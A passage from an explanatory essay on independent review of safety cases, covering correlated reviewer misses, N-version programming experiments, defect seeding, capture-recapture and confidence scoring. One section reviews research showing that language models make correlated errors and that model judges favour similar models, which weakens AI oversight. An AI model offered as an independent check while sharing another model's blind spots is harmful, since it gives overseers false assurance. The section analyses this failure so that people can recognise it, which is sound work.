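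chance that both miss it = E[θ²]

The variance of θ measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. By definition,

Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]²

and therefore

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the 4 per cent from simple multiplication. Since a variance can't be negative, two reviewers from the same pool can't be expected to do better than 4 per cent, and they will match it only if all defects are equally hard to find.

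Suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard, and reviewers miss the easy ones 5 per cent of the time and the hard ones 35 per cent of the time.

| | Easy defects | Hard defects | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both reviewers miss | 0.25% | 12.25% | 6.25% |

The formula gives the same answer. Each value of θ is 0.15 away from the average, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. The true figure, 6.25 per cent, is more than one and a half times 4 per cent, and 98 per cent of the defects that both reviewers miss are hard ones. If the first reviewer misses a defect, the chance that the second also misses it is 31 per cent instead of 20, because a missed defect is probably a hard one.

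Adding more reviewers increases the error in the simple calculation. Three reviewers would together miss 2.15 per cent of the defects, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates gives 0.8 per cent. If one defect in fifty is invisible to everybody in the pool, the miss rate will never fall below 2 per cent, however many reviewers the developer hires from it.

The reviewers in this calculation have never met and are under no pressure. Keeping them apart stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't help with the defects that both find hard. Choosing the second reviewer from a pool of people who find different defects hard would help more. Suppose the first reviewer is a timing specialist with the miss rates in the table, and the second is an air traffic controller who misses 35 per cent of the defects that the specialist finds easy and 5 per cent of those the specialist finds hard.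 The chance that both miss any given defect is 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75 per cent. Each still misses 20 per cent of defects alone, but together they miss fewer than the 4 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Nobody knows how θ varies in a real safety case. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data for programs either, and explored the problem by trying different distributions. A writer can use the formula to show that multiplying two miss rates is unsafe, but can't use it to calculate the correct figure without data about which defects people miss.

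### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The year after that memorandum, Knight and Leveson (1986) published an experiment on real programs, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

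The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They actually did so in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers with different backgrounds still made some of the same mistakes. Shared faults turned up in programs from both universities, and the participant with the most experience of real-time programming wrote a program with several faults that other people's programs also had. Most of the shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves,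 which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is the explanation in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that debugging may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the common ones behind. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later examined mathematically how testing may make each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen to a safety case if the developer's own people remove the mistakes they can recognise before the independent reviewer sees it, leaving the ones that both are likely to miss.

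Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, fiercely criticized the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers' process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They said proper methods would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In a UCLA experiment with six versions, the developers had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

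In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults is a mistake, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six versions and had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the versions had less room to differ. Testing after acceptance revealed five more faults in the UCLA programs, and two of those were identical, a much higher proportion than before acceptance.

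Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of statistical independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent, and Kelly was on that team. The critics could still be right that stricter methods would reduce the number of shared failures, since nobody had compared methods in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson also chose which of their critics' sentences to quote, so the criticism may be stronger in the original papers. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

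The dispute can obscure how much the extra versions helped. In Knight and Leveson's figures, a vote among three programs failed about four times in 100,000, some 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program. A safety case that claimed the 600-fold improvement would have been badly wrong, but a developer might well have thought the 17-fold improvement worth paying for. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many programs written to one specification now that language models write programs cheaply, though the models may share mistakes too.

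Writing a program is a different task from reviewing one, so the figure of ten times can't be applied to reviewers. But there is some evidence that reviewers have the same problem. Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They find this plausible because people who devise tests are likely to overlook the same things as programmers.

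### What independence costs

The further a reviewer is from a project, the less she tends to know about it. For example, the teams that analysed the ammonia plant disagreed about pipe lengths, which its staff could have told them. An outsider also sees what her hosts choose to show her. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance even under the new system, which gave factories time to switch on their filters.

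The joint-miss calculation gives a rough idea of when a more distant reviewer is the better choice. Suppose the alert team's own checker has already missed 20 per cent of the defects, half of them easy and half hard as before. An inside reviewer from the same pool will miss 31 per cent of what is left, so 6.25 per cent of the original defects survive. An outside reviewer may have unrelated blind spots but know so little about the software that she misses 40 per cent of everything. In that case 8 per cent survive, and the insider is the better choice. The outsider would have to miss less than 31 per cent to do better.

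This assumes that the insider reports whatever he finds. If he keeps quiet about a quarter of what he finds to stay on good terms with the project manager, 9.7 per cent of the defects survive, and even the poorly informed outsider does better. (These figures are invented too.) The best choice therefore depends on whether lack of knowledge or reluctance to report is the more serious problem in a given organisation, and two organisations with the same software could reasonably choose differently.

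NASA reports in its handbook on software assurance that independent reviewers found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both had entered operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. It credits new methods, tools and perspectives. This is NASA's account of its own programme, and it gives no count of what the reviewers missed or of what insiders would have found with the same effort. Still, it suggests that people who have long worked on a system can miss problems that others find.

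### Arrangements that ease the trade-off

An embedded reviewer works beside the developers, attends their meetings and can look at anything she likes. This gives her knowledge that an outsider lacks, but after a year she may have adopted the team's assumptions. Rushby regards confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, as a central difficulty in judging a safety case, and a reviewer who has watched a design develop has more beliefs to protect. The IEEE standard includes an "integrated" form of review, in which the reviewers work alongside the developers but another organisation manages and pays them. This still protects against pressure, but is less effective against blind spots. Similar proposals would place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

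Rotation replaces the reviewer before she becomes too attached to the client or its way of thinking. But every new reviewer has to learn the system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this is expensive, as in financial auditing. Their experiment also shows that rotation alone may achieve little. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same factory, and 29 per cent of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. A firm that had to leave one factory could look for work at another, where a reputation for leniency would be just as useful.

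Payment by a third party barely reduces the reviewer's access to the developers, because she can spend as much time with them as before. It has the best evidence of these arrangements, though only as part of a package of measures. It does not address blind spots. Somebody also has to set the fee, and if it is too low, the problem of readings reported without measurement will return.

A separate reporting line is probably the cheapest change. The alert team's reviewer could work for the same company but send her findings to its safety director and the project manager on the same day, so that neither could soften them first. She would keep her access and her knowledge of the system. However, she would still depend on the company for her salary, and the separate line would give her little protection if the safety director wanted the contract as badly as the project manager did.

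The order in which a reviewer learns things also matters. IEEE expects independent reviewers to form their own understanding of the problem, which is hard to do after reading the developer's explanation. A reviewer could start by reading only the requirements and writing down how she would test the two-second limit, including when she would stop timing. She could then read the team's method and ask about every difference. This takes perhaps a day and doesn't restrict her later access, although she will still miss any mistake she would have made herself.

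These arrangements can be combined. For the alert software, the control centre might place a timing specialist with the developer for the length of the project, pay her salary itself, and bring in a controller from another centre for a week at the end. The specialist could open the rig's log at any time and count the runs. The controller might not know the rig well enough to do that, but he could ask why the recorded traffic never contains two conflicts at once.

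## Showing that the review was thorough

At the end of the project, the timing specialist signs the safety case for the collision-alert software. Her signature tells a reader that she accepts the case. It leaves out what she read, how long she took, which questions she tried to answer, what she found and what the developer changed as a result. A fuller record might look like this (the details are invented, as before):

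- Read in full: the timing report and its appendix, the test specification, the test rig's log.
- Not read: the source code, the supplier's report on the display units.
- Time: 22 hours over four days.
- Questions: claims B1 to B8, with at least one possible defeater for each.
- Findings: 12 defects, three of which could affect claim 1.2.
- Outcome: the developer corrected nine and rejected three, with reasons.

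The second line is probably the most useful, because it shows the next reviewer where nobody has looked.

A finished safety case shows very little of how it was reviewed. The *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a British network of safety engineers, stresses that comments the developer rejected leave no change in the document. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form, or card, to fill in for every challenge to a safety case. They derived 16 criteria for it from 46 papers and their own experience. The card records, among other things, who raised the challenge and with what expertise, which version it concerned, why it mattered, how the developer answered it and what risk remains. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested whether they help reviewers. A developer could also fill in fifty cards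 about trivial challenges, so a large number of cards is weak evidence of a thorough review.

### Kelly's four stages

Tim Kelly of York, who developed GSN, set out an order for the work in *Reviewing Assurance Arguments* (2007). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) builds on it:

1. Understand the argument. The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. For the alert software, she should be able to say which document is supposed to establish the two-second limit.
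2. Check its form. She looks for claims with nothing under them, evidence that belongs to no claim, and circular arguments. Software can do some of this.
3. Check that it says enough. "Maximum planned load" means nothing until the writer gives a number of aircraft, and a claim split into four others may need a sentence on why those four are enough.
4. Try to defeat it. She asks whether the evidence and the smaller claims, if true, are strong enough to support the conclusion.

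Each stage is harder than the one before and depends on it. If a reviewer can't tell which evidence belongs to a claim, she can't judge whether the evidence is sufficient, so the Working Group advises her to consider stopping there and sending the case back. Many reviews get stuck early. People who regularly review safety cases complain of "industrial archaeology", meaning they have to dig the argument out of the documents, and their comments then mostly concern presentation. A review may produce eighty comments without reaching the fourth stage. It would help to record which stage each comment belongs to.

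For the fourth stage, the standard lists six things that can make an argument too weak:

- Coverage. Three traffic loads may not cover everything the control centre will meet, such as five conflicts at once.
- Dependency. Two lines of evidence may share a flaw. In an example from Yuan and Kelly, formal analysis and extensive testing both support the claim that a hazard can't occur. They would add less to each other if the analysts and the testers had started from the same mistaken model.
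- Definition. The writer may have drawn a claim so narrowly that it is useless. The standard's example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
- Directness. Evidence about how people worked supports a claim about the software only indirectly.
- Relevance. Tests of version 4.1 may not apply to version 4.2.
- Robustness. A small change in the evidence may overturn the conclusion. The longest alert took 1.8 seconds against a limit of two, which is a thin margin. The standard adds that a narrow pass under pessimistic assumptions may be more persuasive than a comfortable one under optimistic assumptions.

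A reviewer could complete all four stages by looking only at the diagram and never discover that three runs are missing. The standard therefore adds an audit of the evidence, in which the reviewer checks that each item exists and supports the claim above it. During this audit, the specialist opens the rig's log and counts 63 runs. She should also consider how many errors she has found in each item. If she finds nine in a report, she has reason to trust it less than a report in which she found one, even after the author corrects them all, because the author may have made other errors that she missed.

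*The Argument is Ready for Review* (Spriggs, 2012) starts a checklist for reviewers of GSN arguments and recommends that authors always use it too. When authors correct errors of form themselves, reviewers have more time for the fourth stage.

### Arguing against the case

A safety case read from top to bottom gives the reader one reason after another to believe it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, warn that the human judgement behind a safety case is prone to confirmation bias. In structured challenge, the reviewer has to argue against the safety case, and the developer has to answer in writing.

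The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance mentions a third kind of challenge, besides the rebutting and undercutting ones described earlier. An undermining challenge casts doubt on the evidence itself, as the log with 63 runs does. The group reserves "undercutting" for facts that weaken the reasoning, such as the single screen on the test rig. Backing arguments mainly have to withstand undermining, since their purpose is to show that evidence is trustworthy.

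In the guidance's worked example, a developer claims to have identified every threat to a system through a structured brainstorm. A challenger objects that brainstorming is a poor method, and the developer replies that standards recommend it. The challenger then names a threat missing from the register, and the developer replies that it isn't realistic where the system will operate. The diagram shows both objections as defeated, but the second reply deals only with that one threat and leaves the brainstorm's thoroughness in doubt. If the team considered the threat and dismissed it, a reviewer could ask why there is no record of this. If nobody thought of it, the brainstorm missed at least one threat and may have missed realistic ones too.

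Such an exchange could go on forever. The Working Group suggests applying a fixed set of guidewords to every part of the argument and stopping when the set runs out. This end point is defensible only if the guidewords are complete, which nobody can prove. The Working Group also sees value in recording the exchanges so that later reviewers don't repeat the same objections. The developer can decide how to present them, for example in a separate argument beside the main one, which keeps the safety case readable.

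### Planting defects

A record of stages and challenges shows what reviewers did, but not how much they missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a way of measuring this for computer programs in the early 1970s. Somebody outside the review team plants a number of defects, keeps a sealed list, and later counts how many of them the reviewers found. If genuine defects are as hard to find as planted ones, then

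estimated genuine defects = genuine defects found × (defects planted ÷ planted defects found)

Suppose an organiser plants ten defects in a copy of the alert software's safety case, and the reviewers find seven of them along with 14 genuine ones. This suggests that they also found about 70 per cent of the genuine defects, so the case contained about 20 and about six remain.

Ten planted defects are too few for a precise answer. Finding seven of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 35 to 93 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), so the case could have contained between about 15 and 40 genuine defects. The assumption that planted and genuine defects are equally hard to find is a greater problem, because the organiser can plant only the kinds of defect she knows about, as in the practice case for testing reviewers. If the reviewers found 70 per cent of the planted defects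 but only 40 per cent of the genuine ones, the case contained 35 genuine defects and 21 of them remain.

### Counting what two reviewers both found

Capture-recapture estimates how many problems a review missed, and it doesn't require planting any. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. In a safety review, the first reviewer's findings correspond to the marked fish, and a second reviewer's findings correspond to the second catch.

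Let N be the unknown number of defects. The first reviewer finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m defects are on both lists. If the reviewers' findings are independent, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first one's defects as of all defects:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

and therefore

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose the specialist found 12 defects, the controller found 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. The estimate is unstable with such small numbers, since it would have been 24 if they had shared five defects and about 17 if they had shared seven. They also have to work separately and hand in their lists before they talk, because otherwise the overlap could come from their discussion.

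The formula can't count defects that neither reviewer is able to see. If the safety case also contained ten mistakes that everyone in the field makes, the reviewers' two lists wouldn't change and the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 30, and 14 defects would remain instead of four.

Less extreme differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose a large safety case has 400 defects, half easy and half hard, as in the earlier calculation of joint misses. With the same miss rates, each reviewer finds 320 defects.

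| Pair of reviewers | On both lists | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated remainder | True remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two timing specialists, who find the same defects hard | 265 | 375 | 386 | 11 | 25 |
| A specialist and a controller, who find different defects hard | 247 | 393 | 415 | 22 | 7 |

For the two specialists, the estimated total is only 3 or 4 per cent too low, but the estimated number of remaining defects, which is what matters, is less than half the true number. This is because both specialists find the easy defects, and the resulting large overlap lowers the estimate of how many remain.

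The specialist and the controller do a better job, yet the estimated number of defects they missed is larger, so a developer who picked reviewers by the estimate would choose the worse pair. The method is safest to use as a warning that many defects remain. If two competent reviewers with similar backgrounds work separately and each find a dozen defects, but only one or two are the same, there are probably many more to find. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain.

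Lionel Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the method using real inspection data in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be substantial. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Such versions help with hard-to-find defects, but they can't account for defects that no inspector could have found.

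### Experiments on inspection

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili, 1995) reports one of the best-known experiments on how people find mistakes in software documents. Working in teams of three, 48 graduate students inspected requirements documents with known faults. Some read however they liked, some used a checklist of general questions, and others followed scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. Each member of a scenario team looked for a different class.

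The scenario teams had a detection rate about 35 per cent higher than the others. The checklist was no better than reading without one. Team meetings brought no net gain, because the new faults found in discussion were roughly balanced by faults that individuals had found but the team failed to record.

If this carries over to safety cases, a reviewer asked "Is the timing evidence adequate?" will do little better than one with no instructions. She would do better with a procedure such as "List everything that can slow an alert down, and find the run that covers it." Teams should also keep each member's own list, which they need for capture-recapture anyway. However, the participants were students reviewing short documents, and later repetitions had mixed results.

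The pace of review also seems to matter. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, 2009) analysed records from a training course in which programmers review their own work, and found that 200 lines of code an hour or fewer was an effective rate. At that pace, reviewers caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code, so they still missed a third or more. Kemerer and Paulk allowed for programmers' ability but did not assign reading speeds, so some of the difference may come from other traits of people who read slowly.

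Nobody has an equivalent figure for safety cases, but dividing the review time by the number of pages can show that a review was too fast to be thorough. According to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who spends two eight-hour days on it has less than two minutes a page, even if she opens none of the other documents.

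Few experiments have tested safety arguments themselves. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found plenty of research on how to structure and review safety cases, including work on known fallacies, but very little on whether the methods work. They blame a lack of public examples, control studies and funding. A small experiment on review would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant fallacies in a safety case, assign reviewers at random to Kelly's stages, structured challenge or free reading, and count what each group finds. Until somebody does this on a reasonable scale, a writer who cites Kelly's staged method can call it orderly and sensible, but can't claim that it finds most of the faults.

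Habli and colleagues also consider it extremely unlikely that safety case work has no effect. At the very worst, they write, it gives engineers the impression that safety cases are valuable. That impression is a problem if the work could not have found anything wrong.

### Activity that could not have revealed a problem

Rae and Alexander named this problem in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). A safety activity has probative blindness when it makes people more confident that a system is safe without a matching increase in their knowledge of whether it is.

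This differs from ignoring a warning, because the activity never produces one, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a panel of five reviewers spends a week on the alert software's timing report. They check every figure against the appendix, correct the units in two tables and hold a long meeting about the wording of the conclusion. They all work hard, and everyone at the control centre feels reassured. But the three slow runs are in the rig's log, which the panel never asked for. The panel would have given the same approval whether or not the alerts were late.

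A review can miss faults for several reasons. The panel may lack the evidence that would show the fault, ask only about form, or share the developer's assumptions. The review may also start so late that a serious finding would have no consequence, which gives everyone a reason to classify findings as minor. The GSN standard recommends reviewing an argument in stages throughout the project, while the developer can still change the strategy easily. It also suggests that people inside the organisation imagine being responsible for accepting the case and ask what they would find unconvincing.

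After an accident, any earlier review can look incapable of finding the fault, even if it had a reasonable chance and missed it through bad luck. It is fairer to ask the reviewer beforehand what she would expect to see if the claim were false. For claim 1.2, she might write, "If alerts are sometimes late, I expect slow runs in the log, or conditions that no run covers." She then knows she has to read the log. If she can't name anything she might see, the review probably can't add much, and the time is better used for another test.

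Planting defects tests a review more directly. If the organiser deletes three runs from the report and nobody notices, the review can't be relied on to catch missing runs, however long it lasted. The panel can then find out why before it approves anything.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read 500 pages in minutes without tiring. Yu and colleagues asked four models to review four assurance cases (a broader term than safety cases, which also covers security and similar properties). One case was for a pump that gives patients pain relief, and another was for the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go.

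Each request concerned one of Kelly's four stages. The researchers wrote it in three ways: with a plain description of the stage, with step-by-step instructions, and with those instructions plus an example of a human review. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), listed problems and suggested corrections. A member of the research team then scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how informative, coherent and useful it was. The averages over the three qualities were:

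| Model | Plain description | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Instructions clearly helped, much as scenarios helped the students. But the averages don't show that the reviews were less useful than they looked. At the fourth stage, with instructions and an example, the models scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness but only between 3.0 and 3.55 for usefulness. One challenge from DeepSeek-R1 was that some test logs might not support a claim if they did not cover both design and operation. Yu and colleagues count this as a success, but a reviewer could say the same of almost any evidence. "The log has 63 runs and the report has 60" is a far better challenge, but a model can make it only if it has the log.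 Yu and colleagues did not have the documents behind the four cases, so the models sometimes flagged information as missing that a real reviewer would have had.

The study has no detection rate because nobody had a complete list of the defects in the four cases. But the published diagrams contained some known errors, which served much like planted defects. In the pump's case, several claims had the same label. GPT-4.1 found all the repeated labels in one review, and the models consistently found at least half. Two claims were called G3, but only one had evidence under it. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the one without evidence, while Gemini wrongly reported that both lacked it. These are errors of form, though, and an ordinary program can find repeated labels every time.

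A developer could learn almost nothing from the models' scores about which of the four cases was better. The models' agreement on individual scores was close to chance, with Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can also be low because all the scores are similar, and most of the averages were around 3, but similar scores would do little to help a developer compare the cases either.

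All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do much better. One person gave all the scores, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. The study is therefore better evidence about how to set up such a review than about what models can now do.

### When a model is not a second opinion

A second reviewer is valuable for finding what the first one missed, so better models would not necessarily make better second reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more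 similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much more often two models make the same mistakes than would be expected from their accuracy. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. When models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for how capable those models were.

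Neither paper is about safety cases, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from reviewing a 500-page argument. But the same problem affects human reviewers from the same pool, and it may be worse for models, because a few companies supply most of them and train them on much of the same text. Suppose the alert developer drafts its backing argument with one model and a reviewer checks it with another. The second model may rate the wording as convincing for the same reasons that the first produced it, and may fail to flag a claim that the first left out. If the reviewer puts the two models' findings into the capture-recapture formula, the large overlap will suggest that hardly any defects remain. Five runs of one model are even less like five reviewers, because they can reduce the random variation between runs but can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

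A model's review is most useful for tasks where a person can quickly check the result and where people make mistakes mainly because they get bored. It can compare version numbers across 400 documents, look for claims without evidence, or check the number of runs in every report against the log. It can repeat these checks after each revision, which no control centre would pay a specialist to do. It can also suggest challenges at the fourth stage for a person to pursue, if she has time to discard the generic ones. Yu and colleagues warn that this filtering costs money, and that people may come to rely on the model too much.

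A model's review does not count as a second opinion if a similar model wrote the argument, if nobody gave the reviewing model the evidence, or if the human reviewer read its comments before forming her own view. In other cases, an organiser can test whether it counts by planting 20 defects of different kinds in a safety case, giving the case separately to the specialist and the model, and counting how many of the specialist's missed defects the model found. If the specialist misses six and the model finds four of those, the model's review is worth having, even if it finds fewer defects than she does overall. If the model finds only the 14 defects that she also found, its review saves her some reading but gives the control centre no new information.

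## How much confidence a backing argument can add

The control centre now has a timing report, eight claims about how the team produced it and a signed review. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much these should change the centre's confidence in the collision-alert software.

### A pass from a process that may be unsound

Suppose the centre starts by giving the software an 80 per cent chance of meeting the two-second limit. A sound test process passes compliant software 95 per cent of the time and non-compliant software 10 per cent of the time. An unsound process, perhaps one with a clock that stops too early, passes either kind 95 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) If q is the probability that the process was sound, then

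P(pass | non-compliant) = 0.10q + 0.95(1 − q)

and after a pass

P(compliant | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / [0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × P(pass | non-compliant)]

| Probability that the process was sound | Chance that non-compliant software passes | Probability of compliance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 35.5% | 0.91 |
| 0 | 95% | 0.80 |

In the last row, the pass is no evidence of compliance, because the process would have passed compliant and non-compliant software equally often. Backing raises q, so it can raise the result from 0.80 or 0.91 to 0.97. It can't raise the result further, because even a perfectly sound process passes one non-compliant program in ten. Backing can at most restore the direct evidence to full strength, so to get beyond 0.97 the team needs a better test or a different kind of evidence.

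Weak backing also limits what a better test can achieve. If q stays at 0.7, a new test that never passes non-compliant software when the process is sound raises the result only from 0.91 to 0.93. Proving that the old process was sound would raise the result to 0.97. A team in this position should therefore improve the backing first.

A failed test needs less support than a passed one. With q at 0.7, a failure reduces the probability of compliance to 0.24, close to the 0.18 it would be if the process were certain to be sound, because an unsound process of this kind hardly ever fails anything. People who investigate failures but accept passes without checking them therefore have their priorities backwards, at least where the likely faults in a process make it too lenient.

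The calculation assumes that the backing is only about the test. A company that tests carefully may also program carefully, which would be a reason to start above 0.80, but this again relies on the weak inference from process to product. Someone also has to supply the figure of 0.7.

### Scoring the evidence with EviCA

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such figures. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes EviCA, a software tool that turns an assessor's judgements about people, techniques and tools into a confidence argument with a grade on every claim.

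The argument has the same two branches as Hawkins and colleagues' argument, trustworthiness and appropriateness. EviCA divides trustworthiness into personnel, processes and techniques, tools, the form of the document, and its past use. Nair and colleagues took these factors from interviews with safety experts and from 16 checklists used in aerospace, avionics, railways and defence. The factors have equal weights unless the assessor changes them. For each question, the assessor chooses one of five answers, from "definitely not" to "absolutely", and states how sure he is of it. An assessor who knows nothing about the testers can leave his belief unassigned instead of guessing.

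The worked example concerns a hazard log, the list of dangers that engineers have identified in a system. The four questions, slightly shortened, come from a railway checklist:

| Question | Answer | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did someone other than the log's developer verify it? | Yes | 80% |
| 2. Is the team's manager identified, so that somebody can confirm the independence? | Absolutely | 100% |
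| 3. Are there records of who attended the hazard workshops? | Maybe | 50% |
| 4. Is there information on the competency of the personnel? | Yes | 80% |

Questions 1 and 2 are about independence, and each has half the weight. For question 1, the tool puts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on "high", leaves 0.1 unassigned because the assessor was not sure, and holds back 0.5 because the question has only half the weight. For question 2, it puts 0.5 on "very high" and holds back 0.5. It then multiplies each part of one answer by each part of the other:

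- high: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- very high: 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.30
- unassigned: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- held back in both: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- "high" from one and "very high" from the other, which counts as a contradiction: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The tool discards the last two and scales the others up so that they add to 1. It treats questions 3 and 4 in the same way to get a result for competence, then combines the two results:

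| | Medium | High | Very high | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0% | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| Competence | 23% | 46% | 0% | 31% |
| Trustworthiness of the log | 10% | 45% | 28% | 17% |

The last row summarises the answers reasonably well, but the final step misrepresents it. To get a single grade, Nair and colleagues take what they call the median, 0.099, which is the figure for "medium". They conclude that the assessor has medium confidence in the log and very low confidence in his own assessment. But 73 per cent of the belief is on "high" or "very high", and the grade at the midpoint of the assigned belief is "high".

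Nine practitioners saw a presentation of the method and filled in a questionnaire. Six agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. This is only their opinion, since nobody tried the method on evidence already known to be good or bad.

### NASA's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined EviCA and 11 other techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Six, including EviCA, used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which allows some belief to be left unassigned. The last used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. The other three had no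 worked example that they could reproduce or sensibly vary.

In six techniques, good evidence about some matters could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. Three were sensitive to how the analyst had divided up the hazards. One Dempster–Shafer technique had both faults. Graydon and Holloway gave it a system with 21 hazards and calculated how well the evidence supported the main safety claim, on a scale from 0 to 1:

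| Version of the argument | Support for the main claim |
|---|---|
| Fairly good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.80 |
| The same, but very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.77 |
| The same poor evidence, with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.08 |

The second and third versions describe the same system with the same evidence. The low score is arguably closer to the truth, since one uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident even if the engineers have dealt well with the rest. But an analyst could get the high score just by making a longer list.

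Other techniques also had faults. In one, when Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

Their counterexample to EviCA has two engineers who are known to be incompetent. A manager has documented that the engineers work independently, records show that they attended the workshops, and there is plenty of information on their competency, although all of it is negative. An assessor could therefore answer "absolutely" to all four questions, and EviCA's formulas would give very high confidence in the hazard log. The critics also point out that the rule for choosing the final grade would give "medium" whatever the answers were.

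Adding a question about whether the engineers are competent only partly solves the problem. Suppose the assessor is certain of every answer, and replies "definitely not" to the new question but still "absolutely" to the other three. With the weights from the worked example, the formulas still put 80 per cent of the belief on "very high", because the three favourable answers outweigh the more important one about competence.

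### Replies to the critique

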